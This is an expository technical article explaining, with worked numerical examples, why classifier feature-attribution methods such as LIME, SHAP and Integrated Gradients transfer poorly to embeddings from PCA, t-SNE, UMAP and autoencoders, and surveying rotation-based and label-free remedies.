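# Why feature-attribution methods built for classifiers are hard to carry over to unsupervised dimensionality reduction

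## How LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients explain a classifier, and what dimensionality reduction produces

Feature-attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed to that output. The best-known methods, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, date from 2016 and 2017. Their inventors mainly had classifiers in mind, which are models that take in an image, a document or a patient's record and return a number for each possible label.

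Dimensionality reduction is an older field, mostly separate from feature attribution. Its methods turn data with many features into points with few coordinates, usually two, while keeping some of the structure, so that people can look at the data in a scatter plot. The set of points is called an embedding. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, call such plots "nearly ubiquitous" in fields like single-cell biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. A biologist who sees a tight cluster of cells in a plot will want to know which genes put them there. That is an attribution question, but attribution methods that work on classifiers are awkward to apply to an embedding because of what they compute and what embedding methods return.

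### A classifier with three features

Take a made-up model that scores how likely a patient is to have flu. It has three inputs, each between 0 and 1: fever ($x_1$), cough ($x_2$) and sneezing ($x_3$). Its class score is

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.3x_1 + 0.4x_1x_2 - 0.1x_3.$$

A reader can check the arithmetic of a toy classifier, whereas a real one would be a neural network or a forest of decision trees, with no formula simple enough to take in at a glance.

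A patient with all three symptoms, $x = (1,1,1)$, scores 0.7. The fever's contribution to that score is hard to determine because of the term $0.4x_1x_2$. Cough raises the score only in a patient who also has a fever, and the formula doesn't specify how to divide the 0.4 between the two symptoms.

*Toward computing attributions for dimensionality reduction techniques* (Scicluna, Grenier and colleagues, 2023) describes attribution in a general form. A model gives an input $x$ a score $S_c(x)$ for class $c$, and an attribution method returns a value $A_{c,i}(x)$ for each feature $i$, which represents how much that feature contributed to the score. The score is a single number, which the method divides among the features. The paper distinguishes perturbation methods, which change parts of the input and observe the effect on the output, from gradient methods, which differentiate the output with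 respect to the input. LIME and SHAP are perturbation methods, and Integrated Gradients is a gradient method.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A model too complex to describe as a whole may still be roughly linear near one input, and people can understand a linear model. LIME rewrites the input as a row of on/off switches, such as one per word of a document or one per patch of an image. It turns off random subsets of the switches, converts each altered row back into an ordinary input, and queries the model for its score. It gives altered inputs less weight the further they are from the original. It then fits a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients to the weighted scores and uses those coefficients as the attributions.

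In symbols, the explanation is the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $z$ is an altered input, $z'$ is its row of switches, $D$ is a distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how far an altered input can be from the original and still count as near. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to impose a hard limit of $K$ features. Solving the resulting problem exactly is intractable, so they first select $K$ features with the lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares. The fitted $g$ is a surrogate model, which is a simpler model that imitates another and that people explain in its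 place.

Three features have only eight on/off combinations, so we can query them all. "Off" means a value of 0, and we choose $\sigma$ so that the weight halves when every feature is off. The last column of the table is for SHAP.

| Features left on | Class score, the rest at 0 | LIME weight | Mean class score, the rest from background data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, cough, sneezing | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
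| Fever, cough | 0.80 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Fever, sneezing | 0.30 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Cough, sneezing | 0.00 | 1/2 | 0.35 |
| Fever | 0.40 | 1/4 | 0.55 |
| Cough | 0.10 | 1/4 | 0.40 |
| Sneezing | 0.00 | 1/4 | 0.35 |
| None | 0.10 | 1/8 | 0.40 |

The best weighted linear fit gives fever a coefficient of 0.57, cough 0.27 and sneezing −0.10, with an intercept of −0.08. A limit of $K = 2$ would drop sneezing and leave the other two coefficients unchanged.

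The surrogate's coefficient for sneezing is exactly right because sneezing enters the formula linearly. The coefficients for fever and cough depend strongly on the kernel width. As the kernel narrows, they approach 0.7 and 0.4, the slopes of $f$ at the patient's own values. If all eight settings count equally, they fall to 0.5 and 0.2. The classifier is the same in both cases, and the analyst has to choose the width. The surrogate also doesn't match the prediction it explains, giving 0.66 at the patient's own values instead of the classifier's 0.70.

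LIME's main limitation, which Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged, is that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. Users can, however, measure how well the explanation fits the sampled points. Nine years and many variants later, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, still counted fidelity and stability among the method's problems, though they ranked it among the most prominent model-agnostic approaches. Running time depends almost entirely on how fast the model returns predictions. In the original tests, 5,000 queries to a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining a single image took about ten minutes with Google's Inception network.

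### SHAP

LIME's surrogate has the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i, \qquad z'_i \in \{0,1\},$$

where $M$ is the number of features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that five other attribution methods use the same form and differ only in how they arrive at the $\phi_i$. They then imposed three conditions. The surrogate must match the model's output at the input under explanation (local accuracy). A feature that is missing from the input must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features do, its attribution must not shrink. Only one set of values meets all three conditions, and game theorists had known it since 1953 as the Shapley value:

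$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are known. The factorials come from averaging over every order in which the features could become known, one at a time. $\phi_i$ is the average change in the score when feature $i$ becomes known.

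Most classifiers cannot run with inputs missing, so $v(S)$ needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the known features, $E[f(z) \mid z_S]$. They usually approximate it by treating the features as independent, which means keeping the patient's values for the features in $S$, filling in the others from a set of background data, and averaging the resulting scores. Suppose the clinic's background data are four earlier patients, $(0,0,0)$, $(0,0,1)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$. Their average score, 0.40, is the base value, the expected score before anything is known about the new patient. The last column of the table gives the averages for the remaining subsets.

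In that column, adding cough before fever leaves the value unchanged (0.40 stays 0.40, and 0.35 stays 0.35), because the only background patients whose score a cough could raise already have one. Adding cough after fever raises the value by 0.20. The two orders are equally likely, so cough's attribution is 0.10. The same calculation gives 0.25 for fever and −0.05 for sneezing. The three attributions add up to 0.30, the difference between the base value of 0.40 and the patient's score of 0.70.

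The attributions also depend on how missing features are filled in. Fever and cough always occur together in these background data, so an average over patients who, like the new one, have a cough would include only people with a fever. Under this conditional definition, fever and cough get 0.175 each, which is nearly double cough's share under the earlier definition. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that puts these methods into one notation, point out that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent. They regard the choice of $v$ as often the most consequential one in the Shapley approach.

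Computing Shapley values exactly takes $2^M$ subsets, which is hopeless beyond twenty or so features. Lundberg and Lee's way round this, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with a different weight,

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features left on. With three features the weight is 1/3 for each of the six partial settings and infinite for "all on" and "all off", which forces the fit through those two points. With the last column as its target this regression returns 0.25, 0.10 and −0.05 exactly. For larger problems Kernel SHAP samples the subsets and gets an estimate. So SHAP removes LIME's arbitrary kernel width, and the price is that an analyst must now supply background data and a rule for using them.

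### Integrated Gradients

The derivative of a neural network's output with respect to each input is easy to compute, but it doesn't work as an attribution because it can be zero for a feature that produced the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so $x$ would get no credit for the output even though it is the only input.

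Their remedy is to choose a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, and to accumulate the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For the flu patient, the baseline is a person with no symptoms, $(0,0,0)$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line from the baseline to the patient, the slope is $0.3 + 0.4\alpha$ for fever, $0.4\alpha$ for cough and a constant $-0.1$ for sneezing. Integrating these slopes gives attributions of 0.50 for fever, 0.20 for cough and −0.10 for sneezing.

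These add up to 0.60, which is the patient's score of 0.70 minus the baseline's 0.10. The agreement is no accident. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the property has a name, completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

Completeness lets an attribution be read as an amount. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives meaning to both the size and the sign of the scores. With completeness, a score of 0.20 for cough means a fifth of a point on the classifier's own scale, rather than only "less than fever". In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) state that, for all three methods, the scores sum to the output minus a constant. The constant is zero for LIME, the expected prediction for SHAP, and the prediction at the baseline for Integrated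 Gradients. LIME does not guarantee this property, because its fitted line does not have to pass through the prediction.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and completeness provides a way to check the result. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the total attribution with the difference in scores and adding points if the gap is too large. They found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5 per cent of the integral. With 20 points, the flu example gives 0.51 for fever and 0.21 for cough, and a total of 0.62 instead of 0.60.

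A curved path from baseline to input would also satisfy completeness. The argument for the straight path is that it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features that play identical roles and have identical values. All such path methods also have the useful property that their attributions depend only on the function a network computes, so two networks with the same outputs but different internals get the same scores.

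The user still has to choose the baseline, and the attributions depend on that choice. If the baseline is a patient with only a fever, $(1,0,0)$, the attributions become 0 for fever, 0.40 for cough and −0.10 for sneezing. Sarpong and Commey give another example, $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, where the credit splits evenly from a baseline of $(0,0)$ but goes entirely to $x_2$ from a baseline of $(1,0)$. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image for an object-recognition network.

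Attribution methods can disagree even when they share a baseline. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, the variable that sets the minimum, while the Shapley value assigns half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one method over the other is "somewhat subjective".

The flu patient's fever score is therefore 0.57, 0.25 or 0.50, depending on the method, and none of these values is a mistake. Such disagreement is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that no feature attribution is free of assumptions, which seems right. Still, each of the three numbers has a definite meaning, because it explains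 a flu score relative to a specific point of comparison, and a doctor could say which explanation she wanted.

### PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and autoencoders

A dimensionality-reduction method takes a set of data points with $D$ features and gives each one $d$ new coordinates, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$. De Bodt and colleagues distinguish parametric methods, which learn a function from $\mathbb{R}^D$ to $\mathbb{R}^d$ and apply it to the data, from non-parametric methods, which learn only the new coordinates of the given points.

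**Principal component analysis** (PCA) is the classic parametric method, and the easiest to read. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the original features, after subtraction of their means:

$$z = a_1(x_1 - \bar{x}_1) + a_2(x_2 - \bar{x}_2) + \dots + a_D(x_D - \bar{x}_D).$$

PCA chooses the weights so that the first coordinate has the largest possible variance, and each later coordinate has the largest variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. Highly correlated features compress well. In the two-variable example in the tutorial *It’s a long way to the top (if you wanna biplot)*, the first coordinate alone accounts for about 96 per cent of the variance.

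PCA provides its own complete feature attribution, as the clinic's four background patients show. Fever and cough always coincide in these patients, and sneezing varies independently. The first component therefore has weights $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$ and accounts for two thirds of the variance, while the second has weights $(0, 0, 1)$ and accounts for the rest. The patient with all three symptoms has coordinates $(0.71, 0.50)$. Fever contributes $0.71 \times 0.5 \approx 0.35$ to the first coordinate, cough contributes the same amount, and sneezing contributes nothing.

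People often call these weights loadings, but *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)* distinguishes the two. Weights are used to compute the coordinates from the features, much like regression coefficients, while loadings are used to reconstruct the features from the coordinates. The two sets of numbers are the same in ordinary PCA but can differ in sparse versions, which force many of them to zero.

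**t-SNE** (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) has no weights of this kind. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, designed it for data that lie on curved surfaces in a high-dimensional space, where keeping close neighbours together matters more than preserving large distances. The method first turns the distances in the original data into probabilities. For points $x_i$ and $x_j$,

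$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\bigl(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\bigr)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\bigl(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\bigr)},$$

which is the chance that $x_i$ would pick $x_j$ as its neighbour if it picked in proportion to a bell curve centred on itself. From the clinic's patient $(1,1,1)$ the other three patients lie at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3. With $2\sigma_i^2 = 1$ their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

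The width $\sigma_i$ varies from point to point and is smaller where the data are dense. The user sets it indirectly through the perplexity, $2^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. Perplexity works as a smooth count of effective neighbours. It is 2.3 for the clinic's patient and is typically set between 5 and 50 for real data. The method then combines the probabilities in the two directions into a single value for each pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of data points.

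For the points $y_i$ in the plot t-SNE defines matching probabilities with a different curve, the Student t-distribution, which falls off much more slowly:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\bigl(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2\bigr)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}\bigl(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2\bigr)^{-1}}.$$

The slow fall-off compensates for the plot having less room than the original space. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be equally far from one another, but in a plane only three can, so a two-dimensional plot can't preserve all the moderate distances. Heavy tails let moderately distant points sit much further apart in the plot and still match their original probabilities.

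What remains is to move the $y_i$ until $q$ resembles $p$. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}},$$

and the method lowers it by gradient descent from a random start, with

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)\bigl(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2\bigr)^{-1}.$$

Van der Maaten and Hinton describe the gradients of this family of methods as the forces of springs between every pair of points. Each spring pulls its two points together if they are too far apart and pushes them apart if they are too close. The divergence is asymmetric, with a large penalty for separating true neighbours and a small one for placing non-neighbours side by side, so these methods emphasise local structure.

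On images of handwritten digits, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest point had an error rate of 5.75 per cent using the original 784 pixel values and 5.13 per cent using a two-dimensional t-SNE map, even though t-SNE had never seen the labels. t-SNE computes the map from the whole dataset at once and gives no formula for placing an individual point. In *Visualizing stability*, published eighteen years after t-SNE, Zabel, Hennig and Nieselt (2026) call the method a cornerstone of visualising high-dimensional biological data.

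**UMAP** (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) pursues a similar aim by way of a graph. Its theory draws on topology and category theory, but McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, also give a purely computational account in two phases. In the first phase UMAP links each point $x_i$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours and gives each link the weight

$$w(x_i, x_j) = \exp\!\left(\frac{-\max\bigl(0,\; d(x_i, x_j) - \rho_i\bigr)}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

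Here $\rho_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. UMAP chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$. The link between two points may have a different weight in each direction. UMAP combines the two weights $a$ and $b$ into $a + b - ab$, as if each were the probability that the link exists, so weights of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.8.

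UMAP's second phase lays the graph out in the plane. Linked points attract each other in proportion to the weight of the link, and randomly sampled other points repel. These moves reduce the cross-entropy between the weights in the graph and similarities computed from distances in the plot. UMAP minimizes this cross-entropy where t-SNE minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Because of the random sampling, two runs on the same data give somewhat different pictures. UMAP was attractive in practice because it was fast. In McInnes and colleagues' benchmark, it embedded 70,000 digit images in 87 seconds, while a fast implementation of t-SNE took 1,450. They also say that the axes of a UMAP plot have no specific meaning.

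An **autoencoder** is a neural network in two halves. The encoder $f_e$ maps a data point to a short list of numbers, and the decoder $f_d$ tries to rebuild the data point from that list. Training adjusts both halves to make the reconstruction error small:

$$\sum_i \bigl\lVert x_i - f_d(f_e(x_i)) \bigr\rVert^2.$$

Because everything has to pass through the short list, the encoder must learn to keep the most useful information. PCA minimises the same error, but its map must be linear. After training, people often discard the decoder and keep the encoder, a non-linear, differentiable function that accepts any input of the right size. Autoencoders are therefore parametric, like PCA, but their weights are spread across layers and don't directly show how each input feature affects the output.

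### What the attribution methods presuppose

The flu example took three things for granted, and in a classifier they are so easy to come by that one hardly notices them.

Feature-attribution methods for classifiers explain a single, meaningful number. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the model as a function from $\mathbb{R}^d$ to $\mathbb{R}$ whose value is the probability of one class, and when there are several classes they explain each separately. Crabbé and van der Schaar observe that attribution methods in general require the user to select one component of the output. This is simple for a classifier, because the user can select the component for the true label, if known, or for the label with the highest predicted probability.

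A classifier also provides a function that these methods can evaluate. LIME and SHAP can treat it as a black box, but they need its output for inputs nobody has observed, such as a patient with a cough and no fever when the records contain no such patient. Integrated Gradients also needs the function's derivatives at every point it samples between the baseline and the input.

Each method also has a sensible baseline, an input state that represents the absence of signal. In LIME, the baseline is defined by what it means for a feature to be "off". In SHAP it is the background data, and in Integrated Gradients it is the reference input.

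| Presupposition | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meaningful scalar output | The probability of one class | The score of one class, measured from its average over background data | The score of one class, measured from its value at the baseline |
| A function to query or differentiate | Scores for inputs with some features switched off | Scores for inputs that mix the case with background data | Gradients at 20 to 300 points between baseline and input |
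| A sensible baseline | An "off" state for each feature, such as a deleted word or a greyed-out patch | A representative set of background data | A reference input without signal and with a score near zero, such as a black image |

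## Without a label, which number is being explained?

A classifier often returns several numbers, and each has a name, so a user can choose which one to explain. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe an idealised prostate cancer model that outputs the probability of death with treatment and the probability without it. A doctor can ask which features produced either probability, or the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment.

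An embedding returns several numbers too, but they are unlabeled. An attribution method requires the user to choose a component of the output, and Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that the user of an embedding has no principled way to choose, because its axes don't correspond to any quantity the user knows. Their argument concerns the representations produced by neural-network encoders. It is even stronger for a t-SNE or UMAP plot, because the axes are arbitrary as well as unlabeled.

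*Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "explanation target function" for the function that converts a model's output into the single number that an attribution method can divide among the input features. For a classifier, this function is one line of code that returns the probability of the predicted class. Somebody has to design the function for an embedding, and the attributions will depend on that design.

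### Turning the plot changes the scores

Suppose that adding feature A moves a point in a plot by (1, 0) and adding feature B moves it by (0.7, 0.7). A simple way to score each feature is to add the absolute sizes of its effects on the two axes. B then ranks first, with 1.4 against 1. Rotating the whole plot anticlockwise by 45 degrees reverses the ranking, because A now moves the point by about (0.7, 0.7) and B by about (0, 1).

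| | A, original plot | B, original plot | A, rotated plot | B, rotated plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.99) |
| Effect on the horizontal axis | 1 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute effects | 1 | 1.4 | 1.41 | 0.99 |
| Euclidean length | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |

After the rotation, A has the higher score, 1.41 to 0.99, although the points have not moved relative to one another and the plot shows the same clusters and neighbours. Of the scores, only the Euclidean lengths stay the same, and they are almost equal for the two features.

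Nothing in t-SNE or UMAP favours one of these orientations. Both methods judge a plot by the distances between its points, which rotation preserves, so the orientation of a finished plot is an accident of how the optimisation started. (PCA is different. It orders its axes by variance, and a rotated PCA plot is no longer the output of PCA.)

Separate scores for each axis are even less stable than their sum. A quarter turn would change A's horizontal effect to zero and B's to −0.7. In two dimensions, the sum always lies between the length of the displacement and 1.41 times that length, so a feature that moves the point more than 1.41 times as far as another outranks it in every orientation. When the two distances are closer than that, the ranking can depend on the orientation.

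Some methods still give each feature a separate score for each axis. *FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) lists several and objects that a feature may matter a lot for one coordinate and little for the other, which makes its overall contribution hard to see. A worse problem is that the scores also depend on the orientation of the axes, which nobody chose, so rotating the embedding changes them.

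### Candidates for a single number

Several other numbers could replace the class score. In the table, $f$ is the function from features to positions, $x$ is the input being explained, and $x'$ is the altered input that the attribution method varies. The last three columns show what happens to the attributions when someone rotates the plot, slides it sideways or enlarges it by a factor $c$.

| Number to explain | Question it answers | Rotation | Shift | Rescaling |
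|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate, $f_1(x')$ | Why is the point this far to the right? | Scores and ranking can change | No change | Scores × $c$ |
| Norm of the point, $\lVert f(x')\rVert$ | Why is the point this far from the origin? | No change | Scores and ranking can change | Scores × $c$ |
| Inner product, $\langle f(x), f(x')\rangle$ | What puts the point out in this direction from the origin? | No change | Scores and ranking can change | Scores × $c^2$ |
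| Length of the displacement, $\lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert$ | How far does a change in the features move the point? | No change | No change | Scores × $c$ |
| Distance to another point $z$, $\lVert f(x') - f(z)\rVert$ | Why is the point near $z$, or far from it? | No change | No change | Scores × $c$ |
| Membership of a cluster | Why is the point in this group? | No change | No change | No change |

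A shift does not change the attributions for a single coordinate, because attributions explain differences between outputs, and adding a constant to every output does not change those differences. Cluster membership stays the same under all three changes if it depends on relative distances, as when each point belongs to the nearest cluster centre.

Rescaling is the least harmful of the three because it multiplies every score by the same factor, which leaves rankings unchanged. But it prevents comparisons between plots, since a score of 2 in one and 1 in another may differ only because the layouts are different sizes. Meneses and colleagues remark that embedding space has "no intrinsic physical scale", so they judge their own approximations by the angle of a predicted displacement instead of the size of its error.

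The length of the displacement seems a natural choice, but the lengths for separate features don't always sum to the length of their combined displacement. A and B together move the point by (1.7, 0.7), a distance of 1.84, while their separate lengths sum to 1.99. An analyst who wants completeness can measure the distance from a baseline and split it between the features with a Shapley calculation, which here gives 0.92 to A and 0.91 to B. Length also leaves out direction. Two features with equal lengths may pull a point towards different clusters, and a biologist would want to know which. Even so, researchers use something close to length when they rank features from the gradients of t-SNE.

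Meneses and colleagues get a single score by another route. They estimate the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives whose column for each feature shows where the point moves when that feature rises slightly. A singular value decomposition of this matrix finds the directions in which the map stretches the data most and least near the point. With $\lambda_i$ for the amount of stretching and $v_{ij}$ for the weight of feature $j$ in direction $i$, the score is

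$$\phi_j = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1}\,\lvert v_{ij}\,x_j\rvert.$$

This is again a sum of absolute effects, but the axes rotate with the plot, so if A and B both have the value 1, they score 1.003 and 0.997 in every orientation. Because the score includes the factor $x_j$, a feature whose value is zero scores zero, even if changing it would move the point a lot.

### Giving the axes a meaning

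Scores for each axis would be perfectly good if the axes stood for something. Psychologists and ecologists have tried to arrange this for **multidimensional scaling** (MDS), which places points so that the distances between them match a given table of dissimilarities. A common measure of the mismatch is Kruskal's stress,

$$\text{Stress} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i,j}\bigl(d^{\,\text{given}}_{ij} - d^{\,\text{plot}}_{ij}\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i,j}\bigl(d^{\,\text{given}}_{ij}\bigr)^2}}.$$

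Stress depends only on distances, so every rotation of an MDS plot has the same stress. *Rotate First MDS Dimension Parallel to an External Variable*, a help page for the ecology software vegan, describes a crude way to choose a rotation. The user picks an environmental variable and turns the plot until the first axis is parallel to it.

Bibal, Marion and Frénay (2018), in *Finding the Most Interpretable MDS Rotation for Sparse Linear Models*, let many variables compete. Let $Y$ hold the coordinates of the $n$ points, $F$ a set of known variables that played no part in making the plot, and $R_\theta$ a rotation by the angle $\theta$. They try to predict the rotated coordinates from the variables:

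$$Y R_\theta = F W_\theta + \text{error}.$$

Ordinary least squares can't choose between angles. Its solution is $W_\theta = W_0 R_\theta$, so the weights turn along with the plot, and the total error stays the same. The lasso can choose, because it penalises the sum of the absolute weights, and rotation changes such a sum, as it did for A and B. Some angles then need fewer variables than others. The method, **best interpretable rotation** (BIR), picks the angle

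$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{2}\left(\frac{1}{2n}\bigl\lVert Y r^\theta_k - F w^\theta_k\bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert w^\theta_k\rVert_0\right),$$

where $r^\theta_k$ and $w^\theta_k$ are the columns of $R_\theta$ and of the lasso solution for axis $k$, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero weights, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one.

BIR was tested on five medical datasets. For each one, the plot was made from the more complex measurements and explained with the simpler ones. For the hepatitis data, with 30 possible weights, a random orientation needed 9.1 non-zero weights on average and BIR needed 6. For one of the diabetes datasets, with 10 possible weights, BIR needed 3, while a random orientation had a 42.5 per cent chance of needing 7, the worst case. BIR's simpler description was less accurate in only one of the five datasets, where the error was 0.224 against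 an average of 0.219.

BIR searches through angles and works only in two dimensions. Bibal, Marion and colleagues (2021), in *BIOT*, removed the limit by allowing any orthogonal matrix $R$, meaning any combination of rotations and reflections, and by solving

$$\min_{R,\,W}\; \frac{1}{2n}\lVert YR - FW\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\sum_{k}\lVert w_k\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad RR^\top = R^\top R = I.$$

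The algorithm alternates between two easy problems. It fixes $R$ and finds $W$ by lasso regression, then fixes $W$ and computes the best $R$ directly with a singular value decomposition. Bibal and colleagues report that BIOT usually needed fewer variables per axis than competing methods for a similar error, though many of their printed averages are identical. In two dimensions, the older method, BIR, could be much sparser. On data about hunting spiders, BIR used 0.9 variables per axis and BIOT used 8.5, with test errors of 0.085 and 0.081 respectively.

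A good rotation can make an embedding's axes easier to explain, as a study of stereotypes shows. Participants compared 80 social groups, such as students, celebrities and criminals, and the same groups were rated separately on 31 traits. In the original orientation of a three-dimensional MDS embedding, "wealthy" had a large weight on two axes. After BIOT rotated the embedding, it had a weight on only one. "Conventional" and "traditional" dominated another axis, and "not smart" dominated the third. The lead investigator of the original study found the results consistent with current psychological theory.

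However, the axes get their meaning from the variables in $F$, so an analyst who chose different variables could get a different rotation and different scores from the same embedding. A BIOT weight shows how the chosen variables line up with the plot, but it doesn't show how much a feature contributes to a point's position.

Bibal and colleagues also restrict the method to MDS. They write that the axes of t-SNE and UMAP plots have "no particular meaning", because these methods preserve large distances less well than small ones. Lambert, Marion and colleagues, in *Globally local and fast explanations of t-SNE-like nonlinear embeddings*, work around this by dividing the plot into regions and giving each its own BIOT rotation, with the original features as the explanatory variables. In a plot of red wines, free sulfur dioxide explained much of the vertical position near the top, while neither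 it nor citric acid mattered much at the bottom left. Because each region has its own axes, horizontal scores in different regions measure different things.

A neural network can also be trained so that its axes have a meaning from the start. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder whose encoder returns an average and a spread for each of its output units. Training a "disentangled" VAE encourages each unit to respond to only one underlying factor, such as a shape's position or size. If this works, a user could compute attributions for each unit separately and see which factor it represents.

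Crabbé and van der Schaar tried this with two kinds of disentangled VAE. They trained 120 networks on handwritten digits and 120 on dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, and computed which pixels mattered for each unit. The results were hard to read even in the networks they selected for having the most distinct units. A unit would respond to one image but not to a similar one, or depend on the inside of one square but only the edges of the next. Several units often relied on the same part of the image.

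More pressure to disentangle didn't reliably make the units' pixel scores less correlated. As the pressure increased, the correlation fell slightly for the digits (a rank correlation of −0.15) and rose for the shapes (0.43). Crabbé and van der Schaar have a convincing explanation. A network can find both the position and the size of a shape from its edges, so two units that encode different properties may depend on the same pixels. The problem here is more with feature attribution than with the axes, because a list of important pixels doesn't show what a unit computes from them. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that mixing the units loses little that a user could have interpreted.

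### Label-free feature importance

Their own method mixes the units in a particular way. It starts from a classifier with several classes. Instead of explaining only the top class, one could explain every class and weight the results by the predicted probabilities:

$$b_i(f, x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, a_i(f_j, x),$$

where $a_i(f_j, x)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for class $j$. Done this way, the calculation takes a separate run for each class. But many attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are linear, which means that the attributions for a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sum of their attributions. One can therefore add up the outputs first and explain the total in a single run.

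Crabbé and van der Schaar apply the same formula to an encoder, with its output coordinates in place of the probabilities. The auxiliary function is

$$g_x(x') = \sum_j f_j(x)\, f_j(x') = \langle f(x), f(x')\rangle,$$

and the **label-free feature importance** of feature $i$ is $b_i(f, x) = a_i(g_x, x)$. The position $f(x)$ stays fixed while the attribution method varies $x'$. In practice $g_x$ is a thin wrapper around the encoder, and a user can pass it to existing attribution software as if it were a classifier with one class.

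Suppose a point has features A and B and would sit at the origin without them. It lies at (1.7, 0.7), so $g_x$ multiplies horizontal movement by 1.7 and vertical movement by 0.7, then adds the results. A moves the point 1 unit horizontally, so its score is 1.7. B moves it 0.7 units in each direction, so its score is $0.7 \times 1.7 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 1.68$. The scores sum to 3.38, the squared distance of the point from the origin.

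The total is no coincidence. If the underlying method satisfies completeness, its attributions for $g_x$ sum to $g_x(x)$ minus a constant $b_0$, and $g_x(x)$ is the inner product of $f(x)$ with itself:

$$\sum_i b_i(f, x) = g_x(x) - b_0 = \lVert f(x)\rVert^2 - b_0.$$

For Integrated Gradients with a baseline $\bar{x}$, the constant is $\langle f(x), f(\bar{x})\rangle$.

Rotation invariance takes one more line. An orthogonal transformation $T$ is by definition one that preserves inner products, so

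$$\langle T f(x),\, T f(x')\rangle = \langle f(x), f(x')\rangle.$$

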